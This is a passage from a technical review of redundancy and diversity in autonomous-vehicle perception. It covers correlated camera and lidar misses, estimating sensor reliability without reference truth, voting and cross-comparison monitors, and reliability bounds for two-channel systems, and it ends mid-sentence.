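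Possenti and colleagues released software to help engineers test for such problems. Its 94 routines add faults to recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The tester chooses when each fault occurs and how severe it is, so they can learn how two channels respond to a fault but not how often it happens on the road. Possenti and colleagues also point out that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware, calibration or combined faults. Two channels tested on such datasets could therefore look more independent than they are.

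### Joint misses on real roads

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, and recorded which of its 187,544 annotated objects each one found. Readers can use the published shares to calculate each detector's miss rate, how often both would miss an object if they failed independently, and the correlation between their misses.

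| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

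At every distance, the two detectors failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Distant objects are hard for both sensors, which explains part of the overall correlation of 0.40 and makes distance a good example of the varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. But even within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 16 per cent of all objects and 28 per cent of those that the camera detector had missed. The correlation at that range is lower than the 0.24 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured with simulated sensors, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

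The second sensor still helped considerably. The camera detector missed 57.9 per cent of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8 per cent, but only 37.1 per cent were missed by both. The lidar detector had most trouble with small objects, so 16.8 per cent of traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks. Combinations of difficulties were worse than any single one. Both detectors missed 82 per cent of pedestrians who were distant and returned few laser points.

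These figures count misses at single moments, so they are less alarming for a car than they look. Many of the objects were far away or partly hidden, and the car would have had more chances to detect them as it approached. A miss could also mean that a detector had found the pedestrian but placed her slightly wrong. A detection counted only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the annotated box by more than 30 per cent (the shared area divided by the combined area). If the pedestrian's box is 70 centimetres across, placing it 40 centimetres to one side is enough to fail.

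The study could also miss joint failures because annotators worked from recordings made by the same cars, so the count leaves out any object that no sensor recorded. Researchers had also developed both detectors for the same benchmark, so it is impossible to tell whether joint failures come from difficulties the sensors share or from gaps in the shared training labels.

The study gives some evidence on whether failures overlap less as perception improves. Cao and colleagues tested the same lidar detector with three different camera detectors. The lidar detector missed 50.8 per cent of pedestrians. The weakest camera detector found 13 per cent of those misses and the strongest found 27 per cent, so the share of pedestrians that both sensors missed fell from 44.4 to 37.1 per cent. This is encouraging, but the joint miss rate is still thousands of times higher than one in 10,000, so we cannot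 assume that the trend continues among rare failures.

Cao and colleagues did not examine weather, because weather labels apply to a whole scene and cannot be used to explain why a detector found one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next. *RAF* (2026) tested systems that merge sensor data in bad weather, using average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100. Adding lidar to one camera-and-radar system raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4, so the lidar supplied information that the other sensors lacked. Adding a camera to lidar-and-radar systems sometimes raised their scores and sometimes lowered them, probably because drops and snow on the image acted as noise. A sensor that fails for different reasons can therefore make a merged model worse if the software does not detect the failure.

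There is less evidence that radar works in all weather than engineers might expect. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites real recordings in which radar detection remained stable in fog and rain. In its own simulated dataset, however, weather degrades the camera and lidar data but not the radar data, because no validated model of radar degradation exists. The simulation omits, for example, the water that collects on a real radar's cover and weakens its signal. This is a reasonable choice for comparing detectors, but developers could not use such a dataset to show that weather never makes all three sensors fail together, because the simulation assumes that weather does not affect radar.

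### Estimating error rates without a reference truth

Annotators can label only a small part of what a fleet records. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) and *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) explore whether engineers can use the sensors' overlapping views instead of a reference truth. If four sensors repeatedly report an object and a fifth does not, the fifth is probably wrong. A statistical model can use many such patterns to estimate each sensor's error rate.

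*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tried this on real data from five sensors with overlapping views. High-resolution lidar and human labels provided a reference. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as the true reliabilities but did not match them exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) then obtained close estimates from Waymo's driving data, but the results changed with the method's settings. That is a serious weakness, because engineers without reference truth cannot tell which settings give the right answer.

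The deeper problem is that sensors can agree and all be wrong, so any method of this kind needs an assumption about how often they are wrong together. Berk's group addressed dependent failures in an earlier paper on planning sensor tests, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017). A common and simpler choice is to assume that errors are independent given the true state of the road.

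With three sensors, this assumption leads to equations such as the following for the chance that none of them reports a pedestrian:

P(no reports) = π*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃ + (1 − π)*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃

Here π is the share of moments when a pedestrian is present, each *m* is a sensor's probability of missing the pedestrian, and each *c* is its probability of correctly reporting nothing when nobody is there. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, so it can usually fit the data perfectly, which leaves no information for testing whether the errors are independent.

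Suppose three sensors never raise false alarms, and each misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians. All three miss the same 50, and their other misses are independent. The records for those 50 people are identical to records of an empty road, so the method estimates that there were only 950 pedestrians and that each sensor missed 5.3 per cent of them. It then predicts that all three sensors would miss the same pedestrian about once in 7,000 encounters, when the true rate is one in 20.

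Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, applied the same model to lane-keeping systems in 13 production car models. They state the independence assumption openly. Their three signals were the lane status on the dashboard, the confidence of a separate vision system, and the driver's steering. From 39,800 seconds of driving, they estimated that the dashboard reported 47 per cent of the seconds when lane markings were hard to perceive, compared with 80 per cent for the separate system. Both systems use cameras to view the same road, so glare could cause both to miss a problem. The model would tend to count those seconds as normal, so both figures may be too high.

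Methods without a reference truth can help engineers find a deteriorating sensor or select recordings for annotators to check, but they cannot establish how often all the sensors fail together. More elaborate models allow for dependence between failures, although with three sensors they need further assumptions or a labelled sample to estimate it.

### Deliberate attacks

A low correlation between the two channels' failures in road data is weak evidence that they would withstand an attack together, because measurements on ordinary roads weight each scene by how often it occurs, while an attacker can choose the scene. If one kind of object defeats both channels but appears only once in ten million encounters, it has almost no effect on the average rate of joint failure, yet an attacker who discovers it can place it in the road at will.

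A 2021 paper, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a single physical object could evade both camera and lidar detection in systems that combine them. Different physical principles are therefore not enough to prevent joint failure, because both sensors respond to the same object and an attacker can search for one that both networks misinterpret. The paper does not establish how often such attacks would succeed on the street, or whether the same object would defeat different software. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites it among earlier work on attacks and perception errors.

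Later work shows that an attacker may need to hide a vehicle only briefly to cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when the vehicle ahead temporarily disappears from a lidar-based system. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of highway runs. The controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared, and on average began braking 0.6 seconds late. In stop-and-go traffic, the distance between the vehicles fell below a metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent normally. A camera channel could have kept the vehicle in the local model while the lidar missed it, but an attack on both channels would also have to succeed for only about half a second.

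*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible defences, including checking where training data came from, making perception more robust and having the car act cautiously when its predictions are uncertain. Acting cautiously helps only if the system is uncertain when it is wrong, and the small networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments shared almost all of their confident errors. A radar channel would give the attacker a third system to defeat. Developers have to let testers attack all the channels together to find out how much harder that is, because separate tests aren't designed to find a weakness the channels share.

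### Monitors that share the planner's world model

Many newer robots use a learned world model both to represent the present scene and to predict the results of possible actions. Liu and colleagues warn that using the same model as a safety monitor can create a "predictive safety illusion", in which a wrong but confident prediction makes a dangerous action look certified as safe.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of view. If the model's internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A monitor that starts from the same state accepts the plan, as the action guard in the shared-model design does when perception has missed the pedestrian.

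In that design, the action guard can at least use rules of motion written by engineers. But when the planner and monitor share the whole learned model, they also share its predictions about how things move. The model may place the pedestrian correctly, but if it wrongly predicts that she will wait at the kerb, both will accept a plan to drive on.

Separate copies do not solve this if they learned from the same material. Wang and colleagues identify shared representations and data as a source of common failures in models that both predict and evaluate actions. They argue that results count as evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. Liu and colleagues add that one corrupted world model can generate training examples for many other systems, which inherit the corruption without encountering the original attack.

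Both papers are surveys, and they argue this part of their case from how the systems work. They do not measure how often a planner and its monitor make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues recommend a suitable test, which is to count the actions the model predicted would be safe but were actually unsafe. Developers could run this test with a shared model and then with a separate one, and compare the results.

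### Which differences help against which causes

| What differs between the channels | Causes it helps against | Causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Darkness, glare, surfaces that absorb laser light, radar ghosts, most fog | Obstructions, mud, a shared clock, a shared map, shared labels |
| Training data and labels | Gaps and mistakes in one dataset, including deliberate corruption | Objects missing from every dataset, anything the sensors did not record |
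| Algorithms | Mistakes peculiar to one method | Missing or corrupted sensor data |
| World models | Errors in one model's stored state or predictions | Errors in the data that both models receive |

The evidence is strongest for using different sensors, where Cao and colleagues' measurements on real roads show both a substantial benefit and substantial overlap in failures. The evidence for using different training data comes mainly from small image classifiers, and no measurements yet support the argument for separate world models. A different algorithm can be especially valuable for unfamiliar objects, such as a person in a carnival costume, if it only has to detect that something solid is there. The guard in the separate-model design may work this way.

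None of these differences helps when a van hides the pedestrian from every sensor on the car. A sensor mounted further forward might detect her slightly sooner. Otherwise the car has to slow down before its sensors can detect whether anyone is there. At 7 metres per second its braking distance is 3.5 metres, compared with 14 metres at its original speed.

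## Studies of comparison: what agreement and disagreement show

A car benefits from a disagreement between its channels only if its software detects the contradiction and selects a response while there is still room to brake. Developers can also collect such comparisons across a fleet, but frequent agreement between the channels does not necessarily mean that both are accurate.

### One comparison, step by step

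Suppose the camera channel lists a parked van and a cyclist, and the lidar channel lists both and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead.

The software first has to express both lists in the same coordinates and at the same instant. In *CLIFE* (2026), for example, a roadside system for detecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, each list has a timestamp, and each object has an identifier, a class, a confidence score and a box. The camera boxes are in pixels and the lidar boxes are in metres, so the software must convert one to the other. It must also correct for how far the car has moved between the camera image and the lidar scan.

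Next, the software pairs up boxes that overlap enough. At a threshold of 50 per cent, two pedestrian boxes 70 centimetres square match if their centres are 20 centimetres apart, but the software treats them as different objects if the centres are 40 centimetres apart. Two boxes for a car 1.8 metres wide would still overlap by 64 per cent if one were 40 centimetres to the side of the other. Overlap is therefore a stricter test for pedestrians than for cars, and some researchers match objects by the distance between their centres instead.

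Objects without a match, and matched objects with different descriptions, fall into three groups.

| Mismatch | Example | A reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera reports nothing | Add her to the planner's model provisionally and slow down |
| Wrong class | Lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera reports a post | Plan for the object that could move |
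| Wrong place | Both report a pedestrian, one metre apart | Keep clear of both positions |

Misplaced objects may also reveal a fault in the comparison. Possenti and colleagues point out that a calibration fault shifts the data while each sensor still appears to work normally. If the van, the cyclist and the pedestrian are all half a metre too far left in one list, faulty alignment is a more likely cause than three separate detection errors.

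The software then checks whether the mismatch persists, because detectors often miss an object for a single frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that keeps a record of objects between frames, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. In this case, a monitor can ignore one miss but must intervene well before the fourteenth.

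If the car in the pedestrian example compares its lists ten times a second, waiting for three mismatches in a row delays its response by 0.2 seconds, during which it travels 2.8 metres. The deceleration needed to stop in time rises from 3.3 to 3.6 metres per second squared. Waiting a full second would raise it to 6.1, close to full braking. Requiring mismatches to persist therefore filters out brief errors with little delay, but it does not filter out lasting ones. For example, the lidar channel may report a plastic bag as a solid object in every scan.

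Finally, the software chooses a response, such as gentle braking, an emergency stop or switching to another channel. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares several perception models against thresholds derived from a hazard analysis. When one model deviates too far, the monitor excludes it from the merged picture and records the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs. Developers can use these recordings to retrain the models.

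### Deciding which channel is right

A mismatch between two channels shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a fault in either a camera or a radar can produce the same large discrepancy, and suggests using earlier frames as a tie-breaker. If the merged model showed a pedestrian at 31 metres a moment ago, it predicts that she will now be slightly nearer, which supports the lidar detection over the camera's empty road. Earlier frames cannot provide this support if she has just stepped out from behind a van, because she has never been in the model.

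With three channels, the software can take a vote, but the majority can be wrong. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from 48 programs written by AI coding agents and ran them on a million inputs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, in almost a third of the groups, the majority was wrong on at least one input.

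In perception, a vote is especially risky if two of the three channels share a weakness. Suppose a car has two camera networks and one lidar network, and glare hides a pedestrian from both camera networks. A monitor that excludes whichever model differs from the others would then discard the lidar network, the only one that detected her.

Designers can give some votes more weight. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) sets its models' weights using an analysis of what each recognition error could lead to on the road. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit can therefore count for more than confusing two similar speed limits. For pedestrian detection, the same principle would favour letting one credible report of a pedestrian outweigh two reports of an empty road, though this would cause more false alarms.

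### Why agreement is not accuracy

Let the camera channel err with probability *p*_A, the lidar channel with probability *p*_B, and both on the same occasion with probability *p*_AB. Consider only the question of whether a pedestrian is present, so that two channels that are both wrong give the same answer. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, and the disagreement rate is:

P(disagree) = *p*_A + *p*_B − 2*p*_AB

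The joint errors are subtracted twice because each is counted in both *p*_A and *p*_B but never causes a disagreement. As a result, very different pairs of channels can disagree equally often. In the first pair below, each channel errs on 0.0005 of encounters and the failures are independent. In the second, each errs on 0.001 of encounters and their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

| Per million encounters | Independent pair | Correlated pair |
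|---|---|---|
| Errors by each channel | 500 | 1,000 |
| Only the camera channel errs | 499.75 | 499.5 |
| Only the lidar channel errs | 499.75 | 499.5 |
| Disagreements | 999.5 | 999 |
| Both err | 0.25 | 500.5 |

In each pair, the two systems disagree about 1,000 times in a million encounters, but in the second pair both systems miss the same pedestrian about 2,000 times as often. Chance alone would make the number of disagreements vary by about 30 either way, so the difference of half a disagreement between the pairs is impossible to detect.

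Checking every disagreement by hand does not help either, because annotators would find about 500 cases in which only the camera was wrong and 500 in which only the lidar was wrong, whichever pair the car carried. The correlated pair's 500 joint errors are among its 999,001 agreements. Annotators would need to check about 6,000 agreed encounters against an independent record of who was there to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one joint error, and about 12 million if the car carried the independent pair.

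Disagreement is much better at refuting a safety claim than at confirming one. Since *p*_AB cannot be negative, the two channels' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If developers claim that each channel errs no more than once in 10,000 encounters, but the channels disagree once in 1,000, the claim is false. Fleet data can show this without any labels. A low disagreement rate does not put an upper limit on errors, because two channels that always fail together never disagree.

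### Voting among object detectors

How a car combines several detectors can matter as much as how different they are. Nagao and Machida (2026) tested this in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* using CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the correct bounding box for every object. They mounted five cameras side by side on the front of a simulated car, up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, and captured 2,000 images with each. In one set of tests they ran the same detector on the images from all five cameras, and in the other they ran five different detectors on the centre camera's images.

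They then applied three voting rules to the detections. The affirmative rule accepts an object if any version reports it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. Detections from different versions count as the same object if they have the same class and their boxes overlap enough.

Because the final result depends on the voting rule, Nagao and Machida also introduced two measures that don't depend on voting. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that every version gets right. In their example, a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog, so coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third.

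For each image, let *O* be the number of distinct objects that are really present or that some version reports, and let *C* be the number of errors that all versions share. In this notation, coverage is the average over all images of:

1 − *C*/*O*

Certainty uses the same formula, except that *C* counts every error that any version makes. Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of any voting rule lies between the two values. The table shows some of their results. The last three columns give mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed objects and false detections.

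| Versions | Coverage | Certainty | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, centre camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Three camera views | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Five camera views | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Two models | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| Four models | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
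| Five models | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

With more camera views, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903 while mAP fell under every rule. The fall probably reflects poor alignment between the views more than a failure of diversity. Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre, and they attribute the other cameras' poorer scores to objects that appear displaced or hidden. Displacement alone could explain much of the loss. If a camera moves 30 centimetres sideways, a pedestrian 70 centimetres wide shifts across the image by 43 per cent of her own width, at any distance. Her new box then overlaps the old one by only 40 per cent, which is below the study's threshold of 50 per cent. A correct detection would therefore count as an error unless the software corrected for the camera's position.

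Combining different models did better. Four of them under the consensus rule scored 0.609, compared with 0.522 for the first model alone. The best of the four, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 by itself, so the consensus improved on it by only 0.021. Adding a fifth model, the weakest of the five, reduced the consensus score to 0.559, but the rule also changed at the same time to require three reports instead of two. When every model had to report an object, a miss by the weakest model was enough to reject it, and the score fell to 0.410.

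Coverage rose at every step, even when the combined result got worse, partly because of how it treats false objects. If only one version reports an object that does not exist, coverage counts this as a success because the other versions could have corrected it. Coverage also counts a success if only one version reports a real pedestrian. To reach the full coverage value, a voting rule would have to reject the false object and accept the pedestrian, but counting votes cannot distinguish them because each has one vote.

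Phantoms alone can raise coverage. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten objects, for a coverage of 0.80. A second detector finds the same eight and reports three objects that do not exist. The two detectors now share two errors among 13 real and phantom objects, so coverage rises to 0.85, although the second detector has found no additional real objects. Developers who want to know whether a second channel will protect pedestrians should count real objects and phantoms separately.

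Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three from a set of seven models. Pairs with very different architectures had the highest coverage, while pairs from the YOLO family, a series of related fast detectors, shared more errors. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, at 0.929, but their mAP under the better voting rule was 0.551, lower than the 0.570 for FCOS alone. Across the groups of three, coverage correlated more strongly with mAP under the affirmative rule (0.72) than under unanimity (0.41).

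Gottschalk and colleagues found almost no benefit from changing the architecture of their image classifiers. The two results are compatible, because those classifiers differed by one layer, whereas Nagao and Machida's detectors come from different design families. Architecture may matter only when the difference is large. However, Nagao and Machida did not separate the effects of architecture and training, so some of the benefit may come from other differences between the models.

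The study has further limits. All its images come from one simulated town, and it used no lidar or radar data. It tested only three voting rules and left out methods that average overlapping boxes, weighted by confidence. Its scoring also weights a distant parked car the same as a pedestrian in the test vehicle's path.

### Missed objects and false alarms

Every voting rule trades one kind of error for another. Suppose that in a year the earlier imaginary fleet of 10,000 cars meets ten million pedestrians and each car drives 500 hours. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and reports a phantom once in 100 hours. Any two channels share one in ten of their misses and one in ten of their phantoms. A fifth of those shared errors also affect a third channel.

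| Rule for accepting an object | Pedestrians missed per year | Phantoms accepted per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Either of two | 1,000 | 95,000 |
| Both of two | 19,000 | 5,000 |
| At least two of three | 2,600 | 13,000 |

Accepting a report from either of two channels reduces misses tenfold but almost doubles phantom detections. Requiring both channels to report does roughly the reverse. Adding a third channel lets the fleet reduce both kinds of error, although it still misses more pedestrians than when it accepts a report from either of two channels.

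The example also shows how to interpret a disagreement. Each year, the two channels disagree 18,000 times because one misses a real pedestrian and 90,000 times because one reports a phantom, so the chance that someone is really there is one in six. Ignoring these reports would be reckless, but making an emergency stop for each one would mean five needless stops for every real pedestrian. Braking gently while the car gathers more data does far less harm when the report is false, and may be enough when it is true.

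Developers can balance false alarms against missed dangers by limiting one error rate and reducing the other. *Increasing Resilience of Automated Vehicles Against Misperception* (2024) looks for a way to rewrite a safety condition automatically so that it detects as many real dangers as possible while keeping false alarms below a socially acceptable level. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, and the resulting detection rate may still be too low for safety.

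Some false alarms come from differences in precision rather than from phantoms. For example, a planner might leave 40 centimetres between the car and a parked van, which is enough to pass safely, but a cruder backup that draws larger boxes around objects might require 60 and brake.

In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević remove this kind of false alarm by having the guard send its free space to the planner before the planner chooses a path. Free space is the area the guard calculates to be safe for driving. The planner then uses only the area that is free in both local models. In the example, the planned path passes the van with 60 centimetres to spare, and the guard accepts it.

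They checked the design with a mathematical model of the planner, the guard's perception and the final checker. Without sharing the free space, they had to assume that the guard would accept every path from a correctly working planner, which they consider hard to achieve when the two systems differ in sensors, algorithms and timing. With sharing, they could drop this assumption and prove that the checker never rejects a path when the planner and the guard's perception both work correctly. An expert built the model and the proof in less than a month, and a laptop can verify the proof in seconds.

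The proof does not rule out all false alarms. If the guard's perception reports a phantom obstacle across the whole road, no permitted path remains and the car must switch to its backup. The proof also assumes that a path exists in both free spaces whenever both systems work. On a street barely wider than the car, generously sized boxes could leave no such path. Mehmed and colleagues also assume that the planner's side and the guard's perception never fail at the same time, so the proof does not cover coincident failures.

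They put missed dangers outside the scope of the work and suggest that diverse design could address them. Sharing free space should still help with some of them. If only the guard detects a pedestrian, her position is no longer free in the combined area, so the planner steers or brakes for her before any veto. This is cross-comparison with an either-channel rule, so a phantom may also cause an unnecessary detour where it would previously have caused a sudden stop. In *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems*, Mehmed (2020) reports a prototype of the wider monitoring approach on automotive-grade hardware.

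### Separate models, fusion and predictive processing

Engineers can keep the channels' local models separate and compare them, as Mehmed and colleagues do, or combine them. In late fusion, each channel interprets its own sensor data, and software then merges the resulting object lists. Predictive processing instead starts with a model of the street and uses it to predict what the sensors should detect.

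| | Separate models, compared | Late fusion | Predictive processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two object lists | Two object lists | One local model that predicts sensor data |
| Effect of a disagreement | Triggers a defined response | The merging rule settles it | Appears as a prediction error |
| Main weakness | Frequent false alarms | The rule may discard a correct report | A confident but wrong model may outweigh correct data |

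Separate models preserve the evidence of a disagreement, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it difficult to manage two of them without false alarms. Late fusion gives the planner one consistent picture, but that picture depends on the merging rule and may contain no trace of the rejected report. Fusion software often assumes that the sensors' faults are independent and their measurements consistent. According to Possenti and colleagues, that assumption can fail when a frozen frame, a delay or a calibration fault corrupts the data before merging. Giving less weight to sensors whose data look poor cannot correct for a misaligned sensor, because the misaligned sensor's data look normal.

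Bloomfield and Rushby prefer predictive processing because they think ordinary perception is inherently difficult. A neural network has to work backwards from an image to the objects that caused it, often making little use of information the car already has. A model of the street contains information accumulated over many seconds, so they argue that each momentary measurement should not override it.

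Suppose the local model contains a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 14 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts that she will be 28.6 metres away. The lidar measures 28.4 metres, so the prediction error is 20 centimetres. The software corrects the model by part of this error, and the size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the method to a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking aircraft and other moving objects, which in its simplest form uses:

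correction = error × *s*²/(*s*² + *m*²)

The prediction's uncertainty is *s* and the measurement's is *m*. If *s* is 0.3 metres and the lidar's *m* is 0.1 metres, the model shifts its estimate of the pedestrian's position by nine tenths of the error, to 28.42 metres. A camera measurement with an *m* of 0.9 metres would shift the estimate by only a tenth of its error. The formula therefore combines precise and imprecise sensors without ranking them in advance. Predictive processing extends the idea to complex data such as images.

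While prediction errors stay small, a fast process keeps updating the model. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a large error, which they call a surprise, should trigger a slower process that reasons about possible causes. In their example, a vehicle that the car has been tracking suddenly disappears. The slower process might infer that another vehicle is blocking the view, such as a white truck that the detectors have not picked out against the clouds. It adds the truck to the local model as a hypothesis, so the car begins looking for it and can change lanes as a precaution.

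This is an attractive way to handle disagreement, because a mismatch between a sensor and the model leads to an investigation instead of a vote. It also checks the model continuously, but the check depends on the sensors' accuracy. If neither sensor registers a pedestrian and the model predicts an empty road, the prediction errors are zero and the model appears accurate, as in the earlier problem of two channels that agree because both are wrong.

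If a world model assigns too little uncertainty to its prediction of an empty road, the software may also dismiss correct data, such as a few lidar points from a pedestrian, as noise. Wang and colleagues identify stale memory as one way a world model can go wrong. An example would be a model that keeps a pedestrian in her last known place after she has moved. Designers therefore have to test whether the car recognises surprises in time, including people who appear suddenly, as well as how well it predicts ordinary traffic.

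Bloomfield and Rushby expect predictive processing to support only modest confidence, and they do not measure its benefit experimentally. Engineers already use a simpler, related method. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing car that compares its sensor readings with predicted ones. It has one threshold for degraded operation and a higher one for critical errors, and it does not make an emergency intervention when only one of its two sources of absolute position is anomalous. This system checks the car's own position, which is much easier to predict than whether someone is about to step into the road.

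### Tests of runtime monitors

A monitor can also look for signs of failure inside a single detector, without a second channel. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested such a monitor on nuScenes, the city-driving dataset that Cao and colleagues used. The monitor uses summary statistics from the inner layers of a lidar detector over four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed an object. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. About 15 per cent of the test frames were failures.

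The monitor had a 0.704 probability of giving a higher warning score to a randomly chosen frame with a missed object than to one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar monitor that used one frame at a time reached 0.686, so the history helped a little. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects in total, including some that the detector is very sure of.

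The warning threshold determines how many failures the monitor detects and how often it raises a false alarm. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 frames, of which about 152 contain a missed object.

| Share of failures found | Failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 122 | 425 |
| 90% | 137 | 544 |
| 95% | 145 | 643 |

To find 95 per cent of the failures, the monitor has to raise an alarm on almost eight frames in ten, which is too often for a car to brake each time. Even when it is set to find 50 per cent, nearly three in four alarms are false. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a safety guarantee. It predicts failures half a second ahead almost as well as it detects current ones, though the score for this, 0.697, comes from a slightly different version. Some of that success may come from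 errors that persist from one frame to the next.

A monitor of this kind also shares a weakness with the detector it checks, because both depend on the same lidar data. If a pedestrian returns no laser points, nothing in the detector's inner layers distinguishes the scene from an empty road. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains its monitor to recognise when a detector has missed a person, rather than to estimate a general error score. This makes the alarm more relevant to safety, but the monitor still cannot recover information that the sensor did not record.

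Comparison between channels can overcome this limitation, though published tests of complete comparison monitors give less numerical evidence. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* compared camera and lidar perception on a model car in a laboratory and evaluated selected scenarios qualitatively. Aslam and colleagues report extensive vehicle testing of their monitors. To support a stated failure rate, such tests would have to include a reliable record of pedestrians that both channels missed, because a comparison monitor raises no alarm in those cases.

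## Engineering designs that pair a primary system with a checker

Engineers who pair a primary system with a checker need a reason to expect the checker to work when the primary system fails. Published designs rely on very different reasons. How much a checker can help depends on what it checks, whether it has its own perception, whether the design compares the two local models, and what the car does when they differ.

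### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the strongest theoretical argument for a simple checker. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim that they contain no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less and doesn't depend on software, so it may have no design faults.

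Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so they call it "possibly perfect" and assign a probability that it is imperfect. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *q*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect.

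The system fails only if both channels fail. Since a perfect B never fails, every system failure requires A to fail on that demand and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. This gives:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *q*_B

We could not multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels like this, because a demand that defeats one is probably hard for the other. We can here because B either contains a fault or doesn't, whichever pedestrian the car meets next, so learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail to detect that pedestrian.

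Suppose a car's perception misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its developers can justify 99 per cent confidence that a simple backup brake is perfect. The probability of a collision is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 per pedestrian. If the developers could claim only that the brake works for 99 pedestrians out of 100, they could defend only the original figure of one in 1,000, because the brake might fail for every pedestrian that perception misses.

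The bound is an average over the developers' uncertainty. For the imaginary fleet that meets ten million pedestrians a year, it corresponds to 100 collisions a year. But the true number has a 99 per cent chance of being zero and a 1 per cent chance of being as high as 10,000. A regulator might reasonably want to know about that worst case as well as the average.

The two channels may also share a component or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability *C* that a common fault defeats both, and apply the product only when there is no such fault:

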